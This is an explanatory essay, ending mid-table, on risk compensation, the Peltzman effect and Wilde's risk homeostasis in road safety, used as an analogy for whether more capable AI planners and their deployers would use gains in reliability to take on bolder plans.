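# Risk compensation and the Peltzman effect as an analogy for more capable AI planners

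## What risk compensation is, and the question it raises about AI planners

Risk compensation is a change toward riskier behaviour in response to greater safety. Better brakes are the usual example. A driver who gets them can keep the same speed and following distance, and so stop sooner when something goes wrong. A driver who instead goes faster and follows more closely gets a shorter journey, but may stop no sooner than before and crash about as often.

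In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) argued that drivers keep a constant ratio between the clear road ahead and the distance the car needs to stop. Better brakes shorten the stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves only the same relative margin, so on this account the brakes alone add no safety. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described the general idea as the claim that we "use up" added safety through riskier actions.

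Drivers face the same choice with a better view of the road as with better brakes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Buckle Up Your Seatbelt and Behave* retells the story of a colonel named Verner, who cut his hedges to four feet for thirty yards back from a dangerous crossing. Cars then passed faster and covered his garden in dust. Drivers caught speeding by the police pleaded that it was safe to go fast because they could see well at the corner. Verner let the hedges grow back.

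Verner's crossing is the closer parallel to AI, because cutting the hedges improved what drivers could foresee without changing their cars. Here, a planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their results with a model of the world. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a typical one. It uses its learned model to find a promising short sequence of actions, begins to carry it out, observes the result, and plans again from there. It normally looks six steps ahead. When the same trained system had to look twenty steps ahead, it scored 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of four tasks, because small prediction errors compound over longer plans.

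Suppose such a planner gets a better model of the world. It could attempt the same things as before and fail less often. Or it could attempt longer plans and harder goals, until its errors add up and it fails about as often as it did with the worse model.

### Direct effect and offset

The direct effect of a safety measure is the gain it would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. The offset is the share of that gain lost because people do change their behaviour. An offset of 100% means no net gain, and a larger offset means net harm. When risk compensation reduces the benefit of a safety rule or device, economists call this a Peltzman effect. The term is named after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car-safety rules estimated the offset at roughly 100%. Risk compensation is the wider term because it also covers responses to conditions that no regulator introduced, such as a driver's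 response to a dry road or a clear view.

Suppose a region has 1,000 crashes a year, which kill 100 people, and a new device cuts deaths per crash by 40%. If everyone drives as before, 60 people die, so the direct effect is 40 lives saved. But if drivers feel safer and crashes rise by 20%, to 1,200, then deaths fall only to 100 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 72. The device saves 28 lives instead of 40, so the offset is 12 lives, or 30% of the direct effect.

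| Rise in crashes | Crashes | Deaths | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 60 | 0% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 72 | 30% |
| about 67% | 1,667 | 100 | 100% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 120 | 150% |

For the offset to reach 100%, crashes must be multiplied by 1/0.6, a rise of about 67%, to undo the 40% cut in deaths per crash. In general, if a device cuts deaths per crash by a fraction *d* and crashes rise by a fraction *x*, the offset is *x*(1 − *d*)/*d*. The same rise in crashes therefore offsets more of the gain from a less effective device. A 20% rise offsets 30% of the gain from a device that cuts deaths per crash by 40%, but 180% of the gain from one that cuts them by only 10%. A device that cut deaths per crash by 90% would lose its whole benefit only if crashes became ten times as common.

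Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, wrote the same relation in another form. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he set the actual change in safety equal to (1 + *f*) times the expected change, where *f* represents the users' response. An offset of 30% is *f* = −0.3, and an offset of 100% is *f* = −1. The value of *f* can also be positive, when people become more careful and the gain exceeds the direct effect. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the behavior it names. His objection is fair, and it is a reason to treat the offset separately from motives, since a researcher can in principle measure an offset without knowing why drivers changed their behavior.

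Evans reports one such measurement. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a crossroads and judged the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used about three quarters of the extra margin and kept the rest.

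Offsets above 100% also seem to occur. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people using them, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted crossings. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. However, different kinds of people may have used the painted crossings, so the paint may not account for the whole difference.

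The dispute in this field is therefore mostly about the size of the offsetting response. Smeed, a road-safety researcher whom Evans quotes from 1949, expected nearly every road improvement to lead motorists to drive faster, but saw no reason why the extra speed should exactly cancel the improvement. Peltzman has come to a similar view. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Strong, he says that his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and argue about its magnitude in particular cases.

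### Friction, and why the analogy matters

Plans that look sound on paper go wrong in practice because of problems too small to write down. In *On War*, Clausewitz called this friction. His example was a traveller who expects an easy last stretch of road at the end of the day but meets tired horses, hills, bad roads and darkness. In war, he wrote, fog and rain create similar difficulties, and any one of the many individuals in an army can cause a delay.

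A simple calculation connects friction to the choice between accuracy and ambition. Suppose a planner makes ten-step plans, each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one bad step ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds about 90% of the time. If the planner becomes ten times more reliable, so that each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, its ten-step plans succeed 99% of the time. Its hundred-step plans succeed about 90% of the time, as its ten-step plans did before. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and good planners notice and repair errors. But the example separates three things that people often confuse. Capability is how hard a plan the system can carry out at a given chance of success, and in the example it rises a great deal. Boldness is how ambitious the chosen action is. The failure rate is the share of attempted actions that fail,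 and it depends on both capability and boldness.

A far more capable planner could use its added capability to carry out plans more reliably or to attempt more ambitious ones. In the first case, an observer who sees it begin something can assume that it will probably finish. In the second, it may still fail often, but at much larger undertakings. The difference would affect how far people can rely on the planner and how much they should fear that an ambitious plan against their interests would succeed. Human institutions show both patterns. Airlines have used much of their added skill and better equipment to arrive safely, while racing teams use much of theirs to go faster.

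### Who could take back the gain

A private motorist chooses the speed, rides in the car and gets hurt in a crash. With AI systems, these roles fall to different parties, and at least three of them could respond to greater reliability in ways that increase risk.

The planner itself could produce risk compensation without any appetite for danger. A planner that ranks plans by their predicted payoff will rank an ambitious plan higher once its model predicts that the plan will work. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an attempt to reproduce results for a world model called LeWorldModel, offers a small and ambiguous piece of evidence. It compared three trained versions on one task under the same planning procedure, and the version that predicted the next step most accurately did worst at reaching distant goals. One explanation the paper offers is that an accurate model separates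 good plans from bad ones more sharply, so the planner commits to nearly the strongest actions available, which the scoring does not penalise until the end of the plan. The paper did not test this explanation. The versions also differed in how much of the recent past the model takes in, and three versions are too few to separate the two possible causes.

Deployers, the people and organisations that decide which tasks an AI system gets and how closely to watch it, have more obvious reasons to compensate. Imagine a firm whose coding system makes 100 changes a week, of which 5 are faulty, and whose engineers check every one. A new version gets only 1 change in 100 wrong, so the firm raises the volume to 500 changes a week and stops checking. The failure rate has dropped from 5% to 1%, but there are still 5 faulty changes a week, and now they reach customers, even though the system itself has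 not become bolder. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that draws lessons for AI from older technological disasters, warns against mistaking better performance for better safety. It also raises the possibility that operators use safety technology to bring their risk back to the level they tolerate. The paper argues from history and does not measure how much of any safety gain is lost this way, but the firm's case supports its main premise that safety can only be judged in the context of use.

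An AI developer that finds a way to make its models more reliable may feel able to release a model it would otherwise have held back. This kind of risk compensation is hard to see from outside, because testing a model doesn't show what the developer would have done without the improvement. It also takes time, so a safety improvement may bring its full benefit for a while before the next, more powerful release offsets some of it.

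The three can act independently. A planner that never starts taking more risks on its own will still fail as often as before if its deployer keeps giving it harder tasks, and a careful deployer can limit a risk-taking planner to easy tasks.

### Protection and skill

The analogy's weak point is its most famous example, the seat belt, which lowers the chance that a crash kills the driver but doesn't help the driver avoid the crash or arrive sooner. Planning ability is a skill that lowers the chance of failure at any given task and also makes new tasks possible, so a person or system that has it gains something by being bold. Better brakes fall in between, because they prevent crashes and also let a driver brake later for corners and follow closer. Evans expected drivers to respond to changes they can feel at the wheel, such as braking and handling, and found little sign of a response to belts.

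Giving an AI planner a better model of the world is more like teaching someone to drive well than giving them a seat belt, so studies of seat belts cannot settle what a better planner would do. Work on language models has so far mainly used the part of the analogy that concerns protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), for instance, draws on both Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde to explain why interventions meant to make language models safer might cause new problems.

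Another chapter of Evans's book, *Driver Behavior* (1991), distinguishes what a driver can do from what a driver does do. Driving is "self-paced", meaning that motorists choose how difficult to make the task, so they may use extra skill to drive faster or overtake in heavier traffic. Bus drivers have far less choice because a timetable and a route fix much of the job. Among bus drivers in Helsinki and Calgary, those who did better on tests of skill had fewer crashes, though a similar British study found no significant effect. An AI system with a narrowly specified task resembles the bus driver, while one that chooses how to pursue a broad goal has the motorist's freedom. The question of whether greater skill leads to more risk-taking therefore applies fully to the second kind of system.

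There are three views of how the choice usually turns out. The first is that people give up all or nearly all of a safety gain by taking more risk. Its strongest form is Wilde's hypothesis of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept. The second is that people keep most of the gain. Crandall and Graham (1984) concluded this in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, after finding some offsetting among American drivers but a much larger direct effect. The third is that the outcome depends on the stakes, meaning how much a bolder action would gain if it worked and how much better it is to do nothing than to try and fail.

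## The view that safety gains are taken back: Peltzman and risk homeostasis

The claim that people give up their safety gains became famous through an argument about American cars. In the mid to late 1960s the federal government made carmakers fit seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, penetration-resistant windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. In 1975 the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman asked whether drivers would keep the extra safety or trade it for something they wanted more.

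### Peltzman's driver

Peltzman treated safety as a good that drivers can partly trade for "driving intensity", a faster and riskier style of driving that saves time. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, summarises the theory as a "demand for risk". How much risk drivers want depends on what they could earn in the time saved and what they expect a crash to cost them.

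Suppose that driving one mile per hour faster saves a driver ten cents' worth of time on a trip, but adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a crash that would cost the driver $10,000. The added risk costs ten cents on average, the same as the time saved, so the driver has no reason to change speed. Now the government requires equipment that halves the driver's loss in a crash. The extra mile per hour costs only five cents in risk and still saves ten cents' worth of time, so the driver speeds up. Each further mile per hour adds more risk than the last, so the driver speeds up only until the cost and the saving are equal again.

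A driver who responds this way need not be reckless or wrong about the risk, but counts only their own losses. The new equipment protects people inside the car, but some of the additional crashes kill pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who gain no protection from it.

David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, describes the same trade in reverse on Econlib, an economics website. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back. He and his wife agreed, but he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. Economists illustrate the extreme case with the "Tullock spike", a sharp spike in the middle of the steering wheel that would make anyone drive gently.

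Henderson treats the theory as an application of the law of demand, which holds that people buy more of a thing when its price falls. He points out that the law does not determine how much more they buy. When risky driving becomes less dangerous, drivers should do more of it, but their response has to be strong to bring deaths back to the earlier level. He also counts the time saved as a benefit, which a death count leaves out.

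### How Peltzman measured the offset

The theory doesn't determine the size of the response, so Peltzman had to estimate it. To do that, he needed to know how many people would have died if the government had never regulated cars. He fitted a statistical model to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to conditions such as earnings, the cost of a crash and the share of young drivers. He then used the model to predict deaths in the years of regulation and compared the predictions with the actual deaths.

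Peltzman found hardly any difference and wrote that the offsets were "virtually complete". He was most confident in the result that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which is quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

However, fewer car occupants died than the model predicted, and more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. According to Reason's *Spotlight*, a 1976 profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, the total number of accidents also rose above the expected level. The shift in who died matters more to his argument than the unchanged total of deaths. Useless equipment would also have left that total unchanged, but it would not have moved deaths from people inside cars to people outside them. Peltzman's theory requires that the equipment works, because otherwise drivers would have nothing to respond to. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*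 (1975), a longer version of the study, Peltzman took the apparent rise in risk-taking as a sign that regulation had made crashes less costly than the market alone would have done.

### The dispute over his numbers

Forty professors of law and economics discussed the study at a conference in 1975. According to Reason, they raised only the general limitations of such statistics, and most agreed that Peltzman had the best data then available for policy. Reason plainly admired him, but road safety specialists were much less impressed.

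*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt Peltzman's time-series equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. This is a basic problem for his method, which estimates the effect of regulation by comparing actual deaths with the deaths a model projects without it. If 50,000 people die in a year of regulation, a projection of 50,000 deaths implies that regulation saved nobody, while a projection of 55,000 implies that it saved 5,000 people. With an unstable model, a slight change in the fit can move the projection from one figure to the other.

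The critic also complained that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some of them moved together, and that he had left out important factors. Peltzman had run a second kind of test, which compared places with one another instead of following one country through time, and the critic objected that the two tests gave conflicting results about important factors. The critic's final complaint was that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not fit their accident record.

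Robertson disputed the shift in deaths that Peltzman reported. He argued that Peltzman had combined deaths that he should have kept separate and had used poor proxies for what he wanted to measure. If more people take up motorcycling for unrelated reasons, more people will die outside cars, and a model that omits motorcycling may wrongly attribute those deaths to drivers of safer cars. Robertson adjusted the model to account separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the proxies that he thought distorted it. The adjusted model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect of regulation on pedestrian deaths. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981), a later study of vehicles in fatal crashes, found that regulated cars had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists.

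Peltzman's own reasoning also weakens the theoretical case for the shift. If drivers respond to risk, pedestrians should too, and they would take more care among faster cars. Pedestrian deaths should therefore rise less than the drivers' behaviour alone would cause.

Peltzman published a reply to the *Critique* and kept to his theory. The size of the offset remained in dispute, and re-estimates have come out lower than his original figure. Crandall and Graham found a much smaller offset using the same kind of evidence as his, records over time. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. He concluded that safety legislation had been important in reducing deaths, and he saw little or no sign of offsetting behaviour. Neither re-estimate found an offset near 100%.

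*Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's results as proven erroneous. That is reasonable for the claim that riskier driving cancels the whole safety gain, but too strong for the idea that drivers respond to safer cars at all. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* compares a year of Israeli records on three car safety systems with police speeding tickets, and finds more tickets for cars with the systems. When the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break traffic rules, the link held only where there were parking tickets too. So the response may come mainly from a minority of drivers who are already inclined to break rules, and a national average would hide it. The records cannot show that the systems caused the speeding, however, since people who like to drive fast may also choose better-equipped cars.

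### Wilde's target risk

Peltzman's theory allows for a partial offset, but Wilde's does not. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on "one factor only", the target level of risk in the population. Target risk is the level of risk people accept in return for what they get from an activity. It need not be low, and people need not be able to put a number on it. Wilde thought it came from weighing four things against one another.

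| What a person weighs | Example for a driver | A change that would lower target risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of risky behaviour | Time gained by speeding | Paying delivery drivers by the hour instead of by the parcel |
| Costs of risky behaviour | Fines, repairs, higher insurance premiums | Larger fines |
| Benefits of safe behaviour | Insurance discount after years without an accident | A larger discount |
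| Costs of safe behaviour | An uncomfortable belt, or being called a coward | A more comfortable belt |

*Accident Models* (2011), in the ILO's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette half as deadly as the usual kind. If fear for their health is the only thing holding smokers back, they will smoke twice as many, and each smoker's risk of death will stay the same. Fewer people will quit and more will start, so smoking will kill more people in total. People will then give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, until the overall death rate from lifestyle is about what it was. The compensation can therefore spread far beyond the activity made safer.

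The central analogy in Wilde's theory is a thermostat, which turns the heating up or down when the temperature of a room differs from the setting. In the theory, a driver compares the risk he perceives with the risk he accepts, and drives more or less carefully when they differ. The accidents that result from all drivers' actions affect how dangerous the survivors think the roads are, and so how carefully they drive next. A slow heating system or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing, but does not change its average over time. Likewise, drivers who misjudge a new safety device may have fewer accidents for a while, until experience corrects them. According to the theory, the average accident rate changes permanently only if drivers keep misjudging the risk or change the level of risk they accept.

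According to Wilde's theory, the accident rate averaged over time does not depend on the vehicle, the road or the driver's skill, just as new insulation does not change a house's temperature if nobody touches the thermostat. Engineering gives people the opportunity to be safer and training gives them the ability, but in Wilde's account they use both to gain speed, mobility or output unless they also want to be safer.

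Here Wilde claims much more than Peltzman. In Peltzman's theory, the share of a safety gain that drivers take back depends on how strongly they respond when risky driving becomes less dangerous, so a study could find an offset of 10% or 100% without contradicting it. Wilde holds that people take back the whole gain, whatever the device, by changing how they drive, how much they drive or what else they do. He could explain an offset that stayed at 30% for decades only by saying that people had kept misjudging the risk or had lowered their target level of risk.

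In Wilde's theory, the accident rate stays constant per hour of road use, or per head of population in a year, but not per mile. If a better road lets people drive at 60 miles an hour with the same chance of a crash in each hour as they used to have at 40, crashes per mile fall by a third. A long decline in deaths per mile is therefore not evidence against the theory. The ILO Encyclopaedia accepts that accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century, but finds no downward trend per head after allowing for periods of high unemployment. However, *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* describes dramatic falls in deaths and injuries per head, as well as per kilometre, over 40 years in Sweden and the United Kingdom, which counts against the theory.

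### The evidence for a fixed target

The allowance for unemployment points to a difficulty in testing the theory. Wilde, in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, shows that road deaths per head rise and fall with the economy in seven countries. He reads this as a change in target risk, because in good times people get more out of driving and accept more danger in return. He may be right, but people also drive more when they have jobs and money, and more driving would raise deaths per head even if nobody had a target. Wilde would answer that deciding to drive more is a way of taking more risk. That answer is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers infer the target from the accidents it is supposed to explain.

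Road studies more firmly support part of the claim. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a study from New South Wales in which cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width, and lorries about 2 km/h faster. In Texas, drivers went at least 10% faster on roads with paved shoulders than on roads without them. These results show that drivers use part of an improvement to go faster, but not how many crashes the improvement still prevented.

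A Finnish study came closer to testing the whole theory. Researchers put reflector posts on 548 km of randomly selected highway stretches and compared them with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not fall and may have risen. Random selection makes this better evidence than most in the field, but the study tested only one device. Reflector posts mainly help drivers see where the road goes, so the benefit may have been especially easy to convert into speed.

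How much people compensate may also depend on what the situation lets them do. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because some gave people no way to cancel out the change in risk. In their driving simulation people did have ways to do this, and they overcompensated on specific driver behaviours. Hoyes et al. count this as support for Wilde. It does support a strong response, but Wilde's theory predicts that people return to the old level of risk, and going past it on some behaviours is a different result. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which also weakens any conclusion about the risk people accept on a real road.

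Wilde's most practical claim is that safety programmes should try to change what people want. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 published evaluations of workplace accident prevention, in which incentives and recognition generally did better than engineering improvements, personnel selection or discipline. According to the Encyclopaedia, workers may hide minor injuries to keep a bonus, though deaths are hard to hide. The finding is useful whether or not people have a fixed target level of risk, since Peltzman's driver would also respond to a reward for arriving without an accident.

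### Adams and Sweden's change of sides

John Adams, a geographer at University College London, made the idea better known in Britain with his 1985 book *Risk and Freedom*. *"Risk and Freedom" now free online*, on his website, lists the measures to which he applied it, from seat belts and helmets to speed limits and crumple zones. Adams described a "risk thermostat" that guides much of what people do. People who live safely look for some risk, while those who feel in danger become more careful. He contrasted this with what he called the "obedient automaton" theory of human behaviour, in which people accept a safety measure and change nothing else. He argued that protecting drivers from the consequences of bad driving encourages it.

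Wilde and Adams both used Sweden as an example. In September 1967 the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Motor insurance claims fell by 40%, though many people had expected chaos, then returned to normal over the next six weeks. Deaths also fell and stayed down for longer, 18 months according to Wilde and two years according to another account. Iceland saw a similar pattern when it changed sides. Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987) reports a talk to the road transport industry in which Adams said that the Swedish change had produced "a national false sense of insecurity". In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with the critics Robertson and Pless, Wilde gives the same explanation, that drivers were more cautious until they learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

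The fall in claims is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger. Swedish drivers had to unlearn a lifelong habit, which should have caused more crashes, but they had far fewer. But the authorities also lowered speed limits for the changeover and ran a large publicity campaign, and some people probably put off journeys. An unfamiliar task also takes more attention, whether or not it frightens anyone. Any of these could have reduced accidents for a time, and its effect would have faded as the limits rose again and driving on the right became routine.

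The return to normal is weaker evidence for homeostasis than Wilde and Adams supposed. Once drivers were used to the right-hand side, the roads were about as dangerous as before, so almost any theory would predict about the same number of accidents. Accidents would have to return to their old level despite a real and lasting change in danger to support Wilde's theory over the milder claim that people sometimes compensate. The different speeds of recovery are also a problem for his theory. If one sense of danger controlled how carefully people drove, claims and deaths should have recovered at about the same rate, yet claims took weeks and deaths took well over a year. Lower speed limits might explain some of this gap, because speed has more effect on whether a crash is fatal than on whether it leads to a claim.

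### What the theory predicts for a planner

Wilde's theory applies to AI planners more directly than Peltzman's study does, because it predicts the effect of skill as well as protection. A planner that behaved like Wilde's driver would use a better model of the world only to make bolder plans. In the earlier example, it would move from ten-step to hundred-step plans when the chance of a bad step fell from 1% to 0.1%, and to plans of about a thousand steps at 0.01%. It would fail about 10% of the time throughout. Someone who looked only at the failure rate would see no change, even though each failure now wasted far more work and about nine in ten of these much larger plans succeeded.

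Wilde's own measure, accidents per hour, would lead to a harsher prediction. He held that this rate stays constant, and a hundred-step plan takes about ten times as long as a ten-step plan. To keep its failures per hour the same, the planner would have to choose harder steps until each one again had a 1% chance of failing. About 63% of its hundred-step plans would then fail. Peltzman's reasoning predicts only that the planner will become bolder as failure becomes less likely or less serious, not whether the failure rate will rise or fall.

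A planner doesn't read accident statistics and need not feel fear, so something else would have to serve as its target level of risk. It could be the balance in its training between the reward for a large success and the penalty for a failure, or the number of failures its deployer will tolerate. If Wilde is right, improving the planner's predictions would leave its failure rate unchanged, and only a change in that balance or tolerance would lower it permanently.

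## The view that most of a safety gain is kept

The engineers and public-health researchers who rejected Wilde's theory did not claim that drivers ignore safety. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* (1998), called it foolish to think that people never adjust to the risks they perceive. But they denied that people adjust enough to restore the old level of risk, and thought that for many devices people hardly adjust at all.

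Their example is a driver who buys a new car with airbags. On Wilde's theory, the driver would become more reckless until the chance of a serious injury is back where it was. But reckless driving also makes the driver more likely to wreck the new car, which airbags don't prevent.

This objection also suggests why the offset may be small under Peltzman's own theory. Suppose injury makes up a quarter of what a driver expects to lose in a crash, and repairs, insurance and inconvenience make up the rest. An airbag that halves the injury then cuts the expected loss by only an eighth, so even a driver who weighs risks as Peltzman assumes would speed up only a little.

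### Deaths per mile, per hour and per head

Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, tested Wilde's prediction that accidents per hour of driving stay roughly constant whatever engineers do to cars and roads. None of his data fitted it, and he concluded that users can cancel a safety gain completely but do not often do so. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, disputed Evans's seven cases. He argued, for example, that the first was consistent with his theory and that the second contained an error.

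The long fall in deaths per mile is harder to dispute. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, the US road death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde replies that his theory concerns deaths per hour, not per mile, but that would account for the fall only if average speed had also risen tenfold, for example from 20 miles an hour to 200.

The same difficulty arises when different roads are compared in a single year. Evans reports that deaths per mile on one class of rural main road were more than nine times those on urban Interstates, a gap far too large for differences in driving speed to offset. He allows that counting crashes or injuries instead of deaths would change these ratios, but not by nearly enough to equalise the risks.

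Wilde's other reply is that deaths per head matter most, and these showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth. O'Neill and Williams answered that the American rate per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% in the following decade or so, about 39% in all. Both sides can be right about the figures, because a rate that rises until the 1960s and then falls may end near where it began. But Wilde has to explain a fall that lasted thirty years. He could say that Americans came to want less risk, though the fall began as federal car standards arrived.

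These trends count strongly against a fixed accident rate. They don't show how much of the gain drivers kept from any one device, because many things improved at once. Evans's website, Science Serving Society, credits the decline to technology, infrastructure, legislation and changes in behaviour.

Robertson came closer to isolating the effect of the car standards in his 1981 study, which used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After allowing for the type and age of the vehicles, he estimated that about 37,000 more people would have died in those four years without the standards. He compared vehicles with one another, so he did not need to project a national death total as Peltzman had. His estimate includes the effect of any extra risk drivers took, so it measures the gain that remained after any offset, not the size of the offset. People who choose newer cars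 may drive differently from people who keep old ones, and adjusting for the age of the car does not fully remove that problem.

Crandall and Graham estimated both the safety gain and the offset to it. According to Vrolix's 2006 review of the field, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, they extended Peltzman's model to 1981 and added conditions he had left out, such as the share of driving on rural roads and the average weight of cars. The small offset they found was additional deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

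### What drivers can perceive

A thermostat works because it has a thermometer to measure the temperature. O'Neill and Williams argued that drivers have nothing comparable. If the accident rate is the signal, they asked, are motorists meant to study the national accident tables each year and adjust their driving to match?

A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, and a new device cuts that risk by 10%. Someone who knows 1,000 drivers would hear of a death about once every ten years without the device and about once every eleven years with it. To tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence, that person would need to wait about 4,000 years, long enough to expect about 400 deaths at the old rate.

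Wilde replies that a poor thermometer does not change the average temperature. This is true if the thermometer reacts late or errs equally in both directions, but not if it never registers the change. Similarly, drivers who never perceive the benefit of a safety device keep overestimating their risk. Wilde himself made an exception for lasting misjudgement, so these drivers can keep the safety gain permanently.

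Many safety devices are invisible to drivers. Few drivers know, for example, whether their car doors contain side beams, which stiffen the door against a collision. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had measurably changed how they behaved. He argued that drivers were also unlikely to have responded strongly to the 1960s standards Peltzman studied, because they could hardly see most of them.

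Drivers may also respond little to protection they can see. Evans drew on a criminological finding that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. He argued that a likely $20 fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death, because death seems remote on any one trip. He agreed that people would drive very gently in a car full of dynamite set to explode at the smallest knock. The Tullock spike illustrates the same effect. But both examples make death an immediate prospect, whereas a seat belt reduces a risk that already seemed remote.

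This argument is much weaker for brakes, tyres and headlights. A driver notices better brakes at the first hard stop and can learn what they make possible without accident statistics.

### Whether any result could refute the theory

Evans complained that homeostasis had become a "moving nebulous target" as its defenders revised it in response to criticism. This is partly because they have named different things as constant. Wilde used both accidents per hour of exposure and accidents per head of population. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, instead uses the risk that people feel, and defines homeostasis as a psychological tendency with no necessary connection to the actual chance of harm. It found that people compensated for masks at most partially.

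Evans thought it possible that drivers on a modern Interstate feel about as safe as drivers on a country road felt in 1920. If that is all the theory claims, it is compatible with people keeping the whole safety gain, because drivers can feel equally safe in both periods while being far less likely to die in the later one.

Defenders of the theory can also explain away a contrary result by widening the population or the activity. In Wilde's story of the safer cigarette, people balance the risks of smoking against those of their other habits. A researcher who found that drivers had kept a safety gain on the road would therefore have to check that they had not offset it by taking more risk elsewhere. If deaths fell across every activity, a defender could still say that people's target risk had fallen. According to Vrolix, the Norwegian traffic researcher Rune Elvik objected that Wilde explained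 neither how people set their target nor how anyone could measure it.

Wilde's defenders have a partial answer. Hoyes et al. noted that his theory depends on people weighing costs and benefits, so evidence that costs and benefits do not affect how people respond to a change in danger would refute it. This is a real test, but the same evidence would also refute Peltzman's theory, so passing it gives no reason to prefer a fixed target to a partial offset.

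### Evans's scale

Evans rejected homeostasis but accepted that people sometimes respond to safety measures. He classified 24 comparisons of actual and expected safety by the value of *f*, which measures users' response. The table illustrates each result with one of his examples and a hypothetical measure that engineers expect to save 100 lives.

| Result | Value of *f* | Lives saved out of 100 expected | Evans's example |
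|---|---|---|---|
| More safety than expected | Above 0 | 120 if *f* = 0.2 | America's 55 mph speed limit |
| As much as expected | 0 | 100 | Side beams in car doors |
| Less than expected | Between −1 and 0 | 70 if *f* = −0.3 | Studded tyres |
| No change | −1 | 0 | Traffic signals |
| Net harm | Below −1 | 50 more deaths if *f* = −1.5 | A blinking green light |

The first example is uncertain because the fuel shortage and other disruptions came at the same time as the 1974 limit. Casualties also fell on roads where the speed limit had not changed, perhaps because drivers got used to going slower. The evidence from studded tyres is firmer. Researchers secretly measured the speed of Swedish cars on a curve and found that drivers with studded tyres went faster than drivers without them, but still had a larger margin against skidding.

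The blinking light came from Israel, where signals flashed green for two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Crashes increased, and Evans suspected that drivers tried to get through when they saw the warning, and that some then changed their minds and braked, so the cars behind hit them.

The scale also covers changes that make driving more dangerous. A driver in a collision between two small cars is 2.35 times as likely to die or suffer a serious injury as a driver in a collision between two large cars. Yet collisions between small cars caused 30% fewer deaths and injuries per registered car, so they must have happened about 70% less often. Some of this may be because people drive small cars less, or because cautious people choose them, but Evans also cites roadside observations that drivers of smaller cars take fewer risks.

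His 24 comparisons are the ones he found in the literature, so the number at each point on the scale does not show how common that result is. They do show that a single value of −1 cannot describe drivers in general, and that many drivers take back part of a gain.

Such responses don't require a target level of risk. Evans describes the "zero-risk" model of the Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala, in which drivers try to run no risk at all. A driver judges the highest speed at which the car can take a bend and stays far enough below it to feel safe. Better tyres raise that speed, so the driver goes faster while still aiming at zero risk. Every safe trip also encourages the driver to go slightly faster next time, which is why Summala wanted enforced speed limits.

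### Hedlund's conditions for a large offset

Evans sorted results after they were known, while Hedlund tried to predict when people would compensate. Vrolix sets out Hedlund's four conditions. People must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change what they do, and be free to change it. Hedlund's rules of thumb imply that if any one of these is missing, people will probably not compensate. The table applies the conditions to three devices in cars.

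| Condition | Collapsible steering column | Seat belt | Better brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver notices it | No | Yes, on every trip | Yes, at the first hard stop |
| It affects the driver | Only in a crash | A little, through its feel and perhaps a sense of protection | Yes, the car stops sooner |
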